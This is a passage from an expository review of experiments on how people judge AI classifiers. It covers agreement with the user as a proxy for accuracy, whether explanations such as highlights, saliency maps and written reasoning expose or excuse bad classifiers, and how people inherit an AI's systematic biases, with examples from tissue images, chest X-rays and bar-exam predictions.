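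People revised less often after an obvious mistake by the AI, probably mostly because of differences between participants. A participant who seldom revises will produce many of the occasions that count as obvious mistakes, and will also seldom revise on the next face, whatever the AI has just done. When Kovach and colleagues controlled for differences between participants, for the round and for the kind of advice on the next face, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 0.7, which chance could explain. People did still move slightly less towards the AI, by 0.7 points on the probability scale (p = 0.02), which Kovach and colleagues call suggestive evidence. They also found no visible change in how people updated over the 160 faces. People don't seem to lose patience with an AI that is right three times out of four, at least when they are right only 62% of the time themselves and can't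 be sure which of its verdicts are mistakes.

The order in which a classifier makes its errors can affect people's opinion of it. It would make no difference to a perfect reasoner, because three disagreements and twelve agreements justify the same opinion whichever come first. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect of order in a study of 364 participants. Each participant played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children, and saw a classifier label 14 images. The classifier made either no errors or one false alarm, which was mild or severe and came first, last or somewhere in between.

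Trust was lowest, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some moderators who saw the error first said they had started with a poor opinion of the classifier but changed their minds as it got the rest right. People who saw the error last had no later correct answers to reassure them.

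The effect is less general than those averages suggest. Comparisons between individual groups were significant only in the military setting, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, the evidence for an interaction between severity and timing weakened (p = 0.08). Nobody saw more than one error, so the experiment can't show how much further errors would add to the damage.

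Participants in Papenmeier's study rated their trust straight after the last tweet, when the bad classifier had almost always just made an error and the best one had almost always just been right. If the last case counts for more than the others, this timing widened the gap in trust between the two classifiers. It can't explain why trust scores were similar with faithful, random and no highlighting, because the bad classifier's run ended the same way in all three groups.

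*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) tested a longer run of good or bad advice. People estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI of either high or low accuracy. They trusted the accurate AI significantly more. Their stated trust in it rose over the 20 cases, and their use of its advice did not decline. The agreement formula doesn't apply directly because a jail term is a number, but people can make the same kind of comparison by looking at how far the advice is from their own estimate. The result is consistent with trust building gradually over repeated cases, but it doesn't show what people compared the advice with.

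### When the classifier is better than its user

Judging a classifier by how often it agrees with the user has a serious flaw, because the user will reject a classifier that is more accurate than she is. Suppose a moderator is right about 60% of posts and the tool is right about all of them. It will contradict her on the 40% she gets wrong. If she takes her own answers as the truth, she will conclude that the tool is 60% accurate.

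The formula treats the classifier and the user alike, so an agreement rate of 60% could come from a perfect classifier and a user who is right 60% of the time, or the other way round. Rearranging it for the classifier's accuracy, with g for the rate of agreement, gives:

a = ½ + (g − ½) / (2q − 1)

If a user beats guessing but is not perfect, 2q − 1 lies between 0 and 1, so dividing by it puts the classifier's accuracy further from 50% than the rate of agreement is. Someone who treats agreement as accuracy will therefore underrate any classifier that beats guessing and overrate any that does worse.

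In Kovach and colleagues' study with photographs of faces, the AI was more accurate than 98% of participants were on their own. It was right 76% of the time and agreed with participants' first judgements 62.5% of the time. People who had no information about its accuracy guessed, on average, that it was right 67% of the time. After seeing its advice, participants raised their accuracy from 61.8% to 66.2%, less than a third of the improvement they would have made by always following it. The more confident they were in their first judgements, the less weight they gave to the AI.

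Agreement may not explain all of this. Half of the participants read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet at the end they still put its accuracy at 68% on average and had used its advice much as everyone else did. Participants' errors also overlapped with the AI's, probably because some faces misled both. They agreed with the AI 62.5% of the time, compared with about 56% if the errors had been independent. This overlap made the AI look more accurate to them than it otherwise would have.

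Yin and colleagues found a similar reluctance in their first speed-dating experiment. Only 3.4% of participants did as well as the model on the first 20 dates. After seeing both scores, people in all ten groups agreed with the model more often, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and now learned that it had scored 80%. They had evidently not concluded from 20 rounds of comparing answers that the model was better than they were. When Yin and colleagues tested possible reasons for the change, the best-fitting explanation was that people compared the model's score with their own.

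The objection is therefore right about classifiers that beat guessing, but it is much weaker for one that is wrong 97% of the time. If a user is right more than half the time and her errors are independent of the classifier's, she will agree more than half the time with any classifier that beats guessing. If her agreement rate stays well below 50%, she can conclude that the classifier is worse than guessing without knowing exactly how accurate she is herself. Papenmeier's participants were in this position, so the bad classifier would have looked bad to them even if they had plausible doubts about their ability to recognise an insult.

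A moderator can judge a classifier by how often it agrees with her only if she is right about more than half of the posts in question. An older moderator may mistake the greetings that friends use on a teenagers' channel for abuse. If she is wrong about most of those posts, an excellent classifier would disagree with her on most of them, and she would conclude that it was inaccurate.

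## Do explanations expose a bad classifier or excuse it?

A moderator who misreads teenagers' greetings learns little about a classifier by comparing its labels with her own, but she can also judge its explanations. If it labels a greeting offensive and highlights the word "hello", she can see that the reason is bad even if she agrees with the label.

A reason can also make a wrong label more convincing. If the tool highlights "goat" in "hello you old goat", she may accept a label that she would otherwise have questioned. Explanations could therefore expose a bad classifier or excuse it. Experiments have found both effects, and several found that explanations made little difference. In most of these experiments the system was right more often than wrong, so people had to work out which outputs were wrong.

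### Making an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way through, the user has to solve the maze herself to check. If it also draws the path, she can check the answer in seconds by following the line. Fok and Weld compare this to the NP-complete problems of computer science, whose solutions may take exponentially long to find but little time to check.

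Even with a drawn path, the user can only sometimes tell whether the classifier is right. If the path runs through a wall, the user knows that path is wrong, but another may exist. And drawing one path can't show that a maze has no solution.

Highlighted words are less useful than a drawn path for exposing a wrong answer. They show which words influenced the model, but a word can influence it whether or not the label is right. Fok and Weld accept that highlights sometimes reveal an obviously bad reason. They think that more often, highlights either match and strengthen what the user already believes, or conflict with it, and the user explains the conflict away.

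Some simple arithmetic shows how explanations could work in either direction. Suppose a check always finds an error if there is one. A user then has reason to check an answer when

e × L > c

where e is how likely she thinks the answer is to be wrong, L is what a missed error would cost her, and c is what the check costs. Say a missed error costs the moderator 600 seconds of later trouble, and she thinks the tool is wrong one time in ten. A check is then worth up to 60 seconds to her. If the tool flags a post for quoting a banned song, and looking up the lyrics takes two minutes, she won't check. If the tool shows the lyrics beside the post, the check takes 20 seconds and she will. But an explanation may do nothing except make the tool seem competent, so that she now thinks it is wrong one time in fifty. A check is then worth only 12 seconds, and she will skip even the 20-second one.

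By this reasoning, highlighting four words in a 15-word tweet can hardly help anyone, because reading the whole tweet takes a few seconds anyway.

To support their theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did not in 24 cases. In 21 of those, people working with the AI did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the other three, people working with the AI did better, but they also did so without explanations. In all five cases where the explanation did allow verification, people working with the AI did better than either alone.

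The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they counted a written rationale as checkable for trivia questions but not for logic puzzles. Doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone is also much harder than spotting a bad system. They acknowledge that their theory covers decisions about single cases, and that explanations that faithfully show a model's reasoning may still help someone find its faults or predict how it will do on new data.

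### Bad reasons that people noticed

In the best-known example of an explanation exposing a fault, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 training photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever a photo had snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

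Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photos with explanations showing which parts of each image had led to the label, and answered the same questions again.

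| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The improvement in diagnosis is convincing even with so few people. At most two students can have stopped mentioning snow, and even then a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.002. The evidence that trust fell is weaker. Seven fewer students trusted the classifier afterwards, which gives p = 0.016 if no student started to trust it, and a higher value if any did. No comparison group looked at the photos a second time without explanations, and being asked again how the classifier worked may have prompted some students to look harder. All of them had taken a graduate course in machine learning, so they knew that a classifier can pick up an accidental pattern in its training data.

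Still, the test shows that explanations can reveal a flaw that comparing labels cannot. The students saw a classifier that was right on eight of ten photos, and most of the evidence against it was in how it had reached its right answers. Someone who knows that it relies on snow can predict its other failures.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without training in machine learning. They built two classifiers that sorted texts as being about Christianity or atheism. One scored 94.0% on posts from the newsgroups it had learned from but only 57.3% on websites, because it relied on clues such as message headers and authors' names. The other, trained without many of those clues, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on websites, so anyone choosing by the newsgroup scores would have picked the worse classifier. Groups of 100 people compared explanations from the two side by side, and most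 picked the one that did better on websites.

People can also judge a good classifier more harshly because its explanations are bad. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review 40 photos that a simulated classifier had labelled "cat" or "dog". The classifier was right on either 95% or 70% of the photos. Some students saw highlights on eyes, ears and paws, others saw them on background or plain patches of fur, and the rest saw no highlights. The students then predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new photos correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

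Students who saw the meaningless highlights expected more failures than those who saw no highlights or sensible ones. They also gave lower estimates of the classifier's percentage accuracy than students who saw no highlights. Sensible highlights did not improve students' ratings of the classifier on either measure. Nourani and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on the classifier's real accuracy, but with about ten students in each of the six groups, they could have detected only a large difference.

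So meaningless highlights lowered people's opinion of both the classifier that was right 95% of the time and the one that was right 70% of the time. This reaction may have been reasonable, because a real classifier that recognised cats by the grass behind them might well fail on new photos, just as the wolf classifier would. But the researchers had drawn these highlights by hand, so they didn't show how the labels were produced. If an explanation has poor fidelity, people may reject a good classifier for relying on something it never used.

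### Wrong answers that looked more correct

The evidence that explanations excuse errors comes mainly from ratings of single outputs. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, ran two experiments on a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with 349 people in total. The explanation for each digit was the three most similar images from the network's training data, shown beside it with their labels. If the network read a 6 as a 0, the explanation might be three zeros that looked a lot like sixes. A comparison group saw three unrelated digits instead.

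In the first experiment, people rated each label's correctness from 1 to 5. They gave wrong labels an average of 1.82 with relevant examples and 1.62 without. In the second, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. The examples made no difference to ratings of correct labels, which were already close to 5.

These shifts are small, about a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment, and people still firmly rated the labels as wrong. Ford and colleagues suggest that the examples showed the network working consistently from misleading training data. Someone who rates a label 2 instead of 1 for that reason may find the mistake understandable without thinking the label might be right.

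The examples made individual errors look slightly better, but they did not affect trust in the network as a whole. That trust depended on the error rate, which the researchers varied from 3% to 60% in the first experiment and from 4% to 28% in the second. Trust was much lower at 30% errors than at 3%, and about as low at 60% as at 30%.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations excused a bad algorithm in people's own judgements of a case, though not in how much they said they trusted the system. In the study, 218 people judged how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk, using each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. For three applicants, the score matched a reference score set by six graduate students of organisational psychology. For the other three, it was 40 points too low,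 so an applicant with a reference score of 60 out of 100 got 20.

Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. The researchers lowered these bars too for the underrated applicants. One applicant's chart showed a strongly negative bar for final grade, although the CV listed an above-average grade. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have caught the error, and the researchers expected the charts to help people do so.

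The researchers studied expectation violation, psychologists' term for the gap between what a system does and what its user expected. For example, a recruiter reads a CV, forms an idea of the applicant, and is surprised when the score doesn't fit. This resembles the disagreement between a moderator's label and the tool's, except that the researchers measured how people experienced it. On a five-point scale of how unexpected each score was, wrong scores averaged 3.36 and accurate ones 2.74.

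People trusted the algorithm less when its scores were wrong, and Hunsicker and colleagues attribute this drop to surprise. Once they included surprise in their statistical model, the accuracy of the scores had no direct effect on trust. That supports their explanation but doesn't establish it. Participants answered the questions about surprise and trust together, right after judging each applicant, so both answers may express the same opinion of the score. The researchers had also preregistered a different version of the model, and changed the place of surprise in it while writing the paper.

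People who saw the bar charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not (p = 0.003), and the charts did not make those scores any more surprising. When the scores were accurate, the charts made no detectable difference to how closely people followed them. This analysis was exploratory and the effect was modest. The charts explained about 3% of the variation between participants in how far they moved from the wrong scores. People with charts also rated their own understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58 for people without them.

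The wrong scores influenced people even without the charts. Across both groups, participants' ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points on average. The wrong scores were 40 points too low, so participants still rated these applicants at least 13 points below the reference scores on average. Some of that gap may be disagreement with the six graduate students, since participants also differed from the accurate scores by 15 points on average. But the gap is also consistent with anchoring, in which people start from a given number and adjust too little. The charts may have strengthened this effect by giving five more reasons for a low score.

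Researchers have also built explanations designed to deceive, unlike those above. The deceptive explanations raised experts' trust in a classifier they would otherwise have rejected.

### Random highlights and used cars

In other experiments, even very bad explanations made no clear difference. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess strangers' ages from photographs. Most saw a model's guess, and some also saw a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that influenced the model most. One group saw real maps, which tended to pick out the eyes and the lines on the face. Another saw maps from a different model, trained to use background brightness. A third saw random blobs around the edge of the picture. All three groups saw guesses from the same model, so only the explanations differed.

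The model's guess reduced people's average error from 10.0 years to 8.4. Adding a map of any kind made no significant difference to their accuracy, or to how close their answers were to the model's, which the researchers used to measure trust. The average error was 8.7 years for people who saw random maps and 8.0 years for people who saw real ones.

The effect of random maps was not significant, but the data are compatible with them having moved people up to 1.48 years further from the model, which would be a large effect in this task. People's ratings of the explanations are more informative. Those who saw random maps still scored them 4.71 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, against 5.37 for the real maps. Some did notice the problem. One participant wrote that the model had done a poor job of recognising faces, "but the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This was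 fairly sensible, because the model's guesses were as good in this group as in any other.

Nobody could check the model's guess against the photograph, because a face doesn't show its owner's age, and a map that highlights wrinkles doesn't change that. Used-car prices are also hard to check. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the prices in 16 real used-car listings were reasonable or too high. The AI model GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right for 75% of the listings, and it also gave half of the participants a short written explanation.

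| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

People followed correct advice significantly more often when it came with explanations. They rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but this fall could easily be chance (p = 0.515). The confidence interval runs from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about four, so a real effect is also possible. Explanations did not detectably help people tell wrong advice from right. A measure of this ability, d′, was about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, and Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on following right and wrong advice.

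Explanations improved people's decisions overall by about three percentage points, but only because most of the advice was right. If explanations always made people 4.7 points more likely to follow correct advice and 2.3 points more likely to follow wrong advice, they would improve decisions when the system was right more than about a third of the time and worsen them when it was right less often. The 2.3-point estimate is too uncertain to take that threshold literally, and people would probably respond differently to a system that bad. Still, an average improvement in accuracy is poor evidence that explanations expose errors, because accuracy can rise even when explanations make people follow wrong advice more often.

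Mishra and colleagues also showed some people two extra verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications. This information about how the AI had reached its answer made people more likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong. They rejected wrong advice 35.8% of the time, down from 41.9% without the extra verdicts, and their rate of following correct advice rose by about as much. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right equally often whether the two verdicts agreed or not, but people seem to have treated agreement as proof, while disagreement didn't change what they did.

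### Radiologists reading a language model's reasoning

A written argument gives a reader more to check than a coloured picture does, and an expert is better able to check it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, which newer language models have long since surpassed, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

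Radiologists who saw the reasoning did best. They were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. When the model's diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis as the model 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6% if they saw the short answer. With the list, they gave the model's first choice 80.0% of the time. The short-answer group also saw some wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation. If those are included, doctors agreed with 28 of 92 wrong diagnoses (30%) when they saw the reasoning and 34 of 120 (28%) when they saw the short answer, based on counts worked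 back from the percentages. Compared with the short answer, there is no evidence that the reasoning helped doctors spot errors, but it didn't noticeably lead them to accept more errors either.

Other factors probably explain why doctors who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did better than those who saw a short answer. Reasoning step by step made GPT-4 more accurate, so the reasoning group saw 16 correct diagnoses out of 20 and the short-answer group saw 15. The reasoning group was also more willing to accept a correct diagnosis when the explanation contained a mistake (94.0% compared with 81.2%). Its advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model's diagnoses and explanations were correct (p = 0.016). The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, though they point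 out that this excludes the cases where the model's help mattered most.

The list is a clearer example of a harmful explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. But the wrong diagnoses differed between formats, and the list's first choice was wrong in seven cases while the reasoning was wrong in four. Some of the gap may be because the list's errors were harder to spot.

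### Why the results differ

These studies differ in how easily people could check an answer, and in whether they were judging single outputs or the whole system.

| Study | Could people check the answer? | What they judged | What explanations did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, wolves | Easily | Whole system | Exposed a bad reason |
| Nourani and colleagues | Easily | Whole system | Meaningless highlights lowered perceived accuracy |
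| Ford and colleagues | Easily | Both | Slightly excused single errors; no clear effect on overall trust |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Partly, from the CV | Single applicants | Drew ratings towards wrong scores |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Partly, from the scan | Single cases | Reasoning did little against errors; the list went with more of them |
| Chu and colleagues | Hardly | Single faces | No clear effect |
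| Mishra and colleagues | Hardly | Single cars | No clear effect on rejecting errors |

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested how much ease of checking matters with the same kind of explanation. They showed 96 English speakers digits in the familiar Arabic numerals and in the script of Kannada, a language of southern India. People saw a standard version of each digit beforehand, and three similar examples with each of the network's labels. The network was wrong on 9 of the 21 digits in each script.

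Leaving out neutral ratings, people recognised 77% of the wrong labels for familiar digits but only 43% for Kannada ones. They spent about 15 seconds on either kind. They rated the examples shown with wrong Kannada labels 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, even though they missed most of the errors. Everyone saw examples, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them. It does show that examples don't make up for not knowing what a digit should look like, because someone who can't recognise a digit also can't judge whether similar examples support its label.

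Whether an explanation excuses a classifier also depends on how bad the classifier is. In the experiments with familiar digits, the examples made single errors look a little better but did not restore trust in a network that was wrong 30% or 60% of the time. A person who has seen many obvious errors has better evidence about the system than any one explanation provides. The classifier with 3% accuracy was an extreme case, so highlighting was unlikely to excuse it. Explanations can more easily mislead people when errors are rarer and harder to see, as they were for the people judging applicants and cars.

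Explanations exposed bad classifiers most clearly when people were judging a whole system. Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants whether the classifier would work in the real world, or which of two would do better, and Nourani and colleagues asked how accurate it was. None of the experiments on single decisions gives good evidence that explanations helped people reject wrong answers. That may be partly because the studies that found exposure used deliberately silly reasons and photos anyone could judge. The participant who noticed that the age model was using the wrong parts of the photo but accepted its answer anyway suggests another cause. People guessing an age want an answer and will use one that sounds right even if the reason for it is bad, while people judging a system have more cause to care how it gets its answers.

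If so, explanations may be more useful to the manager who decides whether to keep the moderation tool than to the moderator reviewing posts. A moderator who sees "hello" highlighted learns little about the next label, but a few dozen such highlights would give her manager a good reason to look for another tool.

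## What if the classifier is consistently wrong about only one kind of case?

A manager who reads a few dozen explanations will probably spot a tool that reacts to "hello", because greetings are common, but she could easily miss a fault that affects only teenage slang. If one post in twenty contains slang, a batch of 40 will include about two, and the other 38 will make the tool look reliable.

### How correct cases hide the wrong ones

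Suppose 5% of posts contain slang, and the tool mislabels all of them but gets everything else right, so it is 95% accurate. A moderator who labels 90% of posts correctly, whether or not they contain slang, will agree with the tool on 86% of posts. She would agree with a perfect tool on 90%. She needs about 700 posts to tell those two rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

If she counts only the slang posts, she will agree with the faulty tool on 10% of them and with a perfect one on 90%. Three slang posts are then enough for her to work out which tool she has, with less than a 3% chance of error, and she will see three in about 60 posts. But she has to know to count slang posts. She could just as well sort the posts by length, topic or time of day, and she can't tell from a single wrong label which sorting is useful.

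She may also struggle with the same posts as the tool. If she can only guess at slang, counting won't help her, because her guesses will match any tool's answers about half the time. Cases that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too, as the photographs of faces were in Kovach and colleagues' study.

The correct labels also give her less reason to check. If she again loses 600 seconds to each missed error, and she believes that the tool errs one time in twenty, she will spend up to 30 seconds checking any post. The label on a slang post is certain to be wrong, so she should be willing to spend up to 600 seconds checking one. Her accurate belief about the overall error rate leads her to skip checks on slang posts, where she needs them most.

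A developer's accuracy figure can hide the same kind of fault. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes models trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to find fluid in the lungs, collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts. The models did well overall, but most were more accurate for some groups than others, with gaps between men and women and between white and Black patients. The models could also predict a patient's race, gender and age from the X-ray, and those that did this better tended to have larger gaps.

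### A wrong label above a visible answer

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, built a task in which the AI had a fault of this kind that anyone who looked could see. Each image was a grid of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells representing a tissue sample. A sample with more dark cells was positive for an invented disease, and one with more light cells was negative. (Half of the participants learned the opposite rule, which doesn't affect what follows.) Participants had to classify at least five of six practice images correctly before they could start.

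In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 images, ten at each of six ratios of dark to light cells: 80/20, 70/30, 60/40, 40/60, 30/70 and 20/80. Eighty-four students worked alone. The other 85 saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each image, which the researchers presented as an AI's recommendation. The label was wrong only on the ten 40/60 images, which were labelled positive although most of their cells were light. The researchers kept these images out of the first ten trials so that the students would start with some trust in the AI. The students saw the label together with the image, whereas Papenmeier's participants had already judged the same posts themselves.

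Students with the AI misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 images, compared with 0.69 for students working alone. Both groups made almost no errors on the other images. (The paper's table of error rates gives 19% for the assisted students, which would be 1.9 images, but the gap is large either way.)

The AI was right on 83% of the images. Students who used it got about 96% right, while students without it got about 98% right. The task was so easy that the AI could do little except lower students' accuracy, but it was right too often to look bad.

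Still, the assisted students gave the right answer to 78% of the images on which the AI was wrong, but their results varied widely. The standard deviation of their errors was 3.17, compared with about 1.3 if every student had had the same 22% chance of misjudging each image. One explanation that fits is that about one student in six followed nearly every wrong label and the rest did about as well as students working alone, though other mixtures would also fit. In any case, the average of about two errors doesn't describe a typical student.

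Students who made more of these errors also thought the AI was more accurate (a correlation of 0.56) and more helpful (0.54). Perhaps they trusted it more to begin with and so followed it more. Or following it could have kept their opinion of it high, because someone who accepts the label without studying the image won't notice that the two conflict. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and both may be true.

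### Errors that continued without the AI

Vicente and Matute then ran two online experiments to see what people would do once the AI was gone. In Experiment 2, 199 people classified the same 60 images, but only half of the people had the AI's help. Everyone then classified 25 more images without it. In Experiment 3, 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, in an order that varied between people. The AI again mislabeled every 40/60 image, including all ten in Experiment 3, where it labeled 40 images in total.

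| Group | 40/60 images misjudged, first phase | 40/60 images misjudged, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who started with the AI misjudged more of the second five 40/60 images than of the first five. They seem to have relied on the AI more as they got used to it, though tiredness may have played a part. After the AI was removed, their error rate fell by about half in Experiment 2 but was still more than three times that of people who never had the AI. In Experiment 3, it hardly fell.

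The researchers had expected people who first did the task alone to resist the AI's mistakes later. But as the bottom row of the table shows, these people misjudged only 7% of the 40/60 images when working alone, then 37% as soon as the wrong labels appeared.

The phases without the AI also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had already used the AI tended to give these images the label it had wrongly given to the 40/60 images. In Experiment 2, they did so for an average of 2.9 of the five images, compared with 2.2 among people who had not used it. In Experiment 3, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

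Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the lasting errors. People may need time to go back to looking carefully, or they may have learned from the AI's labels. People's answers on the evenly split images favour learning, and so does the fact that all 60 of the AI's labels fit one simple rule, that a sample is positive if more than about 35% of its cells are dark. Someone who learned that rule would misjudge the 40/60 images, call the evenly split ones positive and get everything else right, which is close to what people did. They were not told the right answers during the task, so nothing would have corrected the cut-off.

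Many of them had noticed that the AI made mistakes. Afterwards, 58% of those who used it in Experiment 2 said so, as did 80.7% in Experiment 3. People can also be roughly right about how often an AI errs and still follow it into its errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a later study with the same task, included 59 students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy. On average, they estimated that 22.3% of its labels were wrong, when 16.7% were. Yet they misjudged 29% of the 40/60 images while they had the AI and 19% afterwards. The study also tested warnings, which reduced such errors. In a second experiment, the AI mislabelled the 60/40 images instead, and people's errors moved to those images too, so the errors weren't due to anything peculiar about the 40/60 images.

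People also pick up bias from machines in other tasks. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people grew more biased the longer they worked with a biased AI, and that they underestimated its influence on them. The tasks included judging the direction of motion and the emotion in a set of faces.

A shift of this kind may not show up in people's scores. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared an AI that makes recommendations with one that helps users weigh hypotheses, in an experiment with 290 people. Performance was the same with both, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence before deciding and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to this as novices.

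In the tissue task, people had a clear rule and could see the answer. They may follow a biased system much more when they can't see the answer. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied people who screened job applicants with advice from AI that favoured some races over others. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, although without AI they chose from the different groups at equal rates.

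### X-ray models that looked at the bones

Unlike students sorting coloured squares, clinicians have training to fall back on and something to lose. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on real cases of acute respiratory failure. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the study's faulty AI models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age from chest X-rays, and they presented its output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia.

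The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and X-ray, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two patients without AI, then three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray, like the saliency maps in the age-guessing experiment.

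| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps showed the fault about as clearly as heatmaps can. For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap highlighted part of the lung, while the biased model's highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and spine, because bones lose density with age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions.

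Clinicians with heatmaps did 2.3 points better on the biased cases than those without, but the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so chance could explain the difference. Heatmaps may have undone a good part of the damage or none of it, but they are unlikely to have undone it all.

Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses that the patients didn't have, as one would expect if they believed a model that gave old patients high pneumonia scores. They had little chance to discover the pattern, since each of them saw only three biased cases, mixed in with accurate ones, and a single old patient with a high pneumonia score is not suspicious. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants didn't know that an AI's errors could depend systematically on a patient's demographics. The students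 who caught the wolf classifier relying on snow had all taken a machine learning course and were asked to judge the classifier, while these clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

The figures also show how a hospital could be pleased with such a model even though it makes some patients' diagnoses worse. Suppose the model behaves like the standard model for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, and clinicians respond as they did in the experiment without heatmaps. Their average accuracy will rise as long as the biased predictions affect fewer than about 20% of patients (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20). If 10% of patients are over 80 and get the biased predictions, overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points, but those patients' diagnoses are 11 points less accurate than they would be without the model. With heatmaps the threshold is about 33%, so average accuracy could rise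 even if the biased predictions affected more patients.

The experiment was an online survey, whereas clinicians at a bedside can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, though they may also have less time. An editorial published with the study, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, suggests that time pressure would make matters worse.

### A rule that nobody worked out

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a model much simpler than the biased X-ray ones to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which is required to practise law in the United States. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass, and it ignored grades, test scores and class rank.

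This model, which predicts that every Black man fails and everyone else passes, was 93.7% accurate on records of about 20,000 people who took the exam in the 1990s. A model that passed everybody would have been 94.8% accurate, because 94.8% of those people passed. The two models differ only in their predictions for Black men. The discriminatory model gains a correct prediction for each Black man who failed and loses one for each who passed. It ends up 1.1 points behind, a net loss of about 220 correct predictions, so most of the Black men it predicted would fail had passed. Accuracy is almost useless for judging this model, because nearly everyone passes and any model that mostly predicts "pass" will score well.

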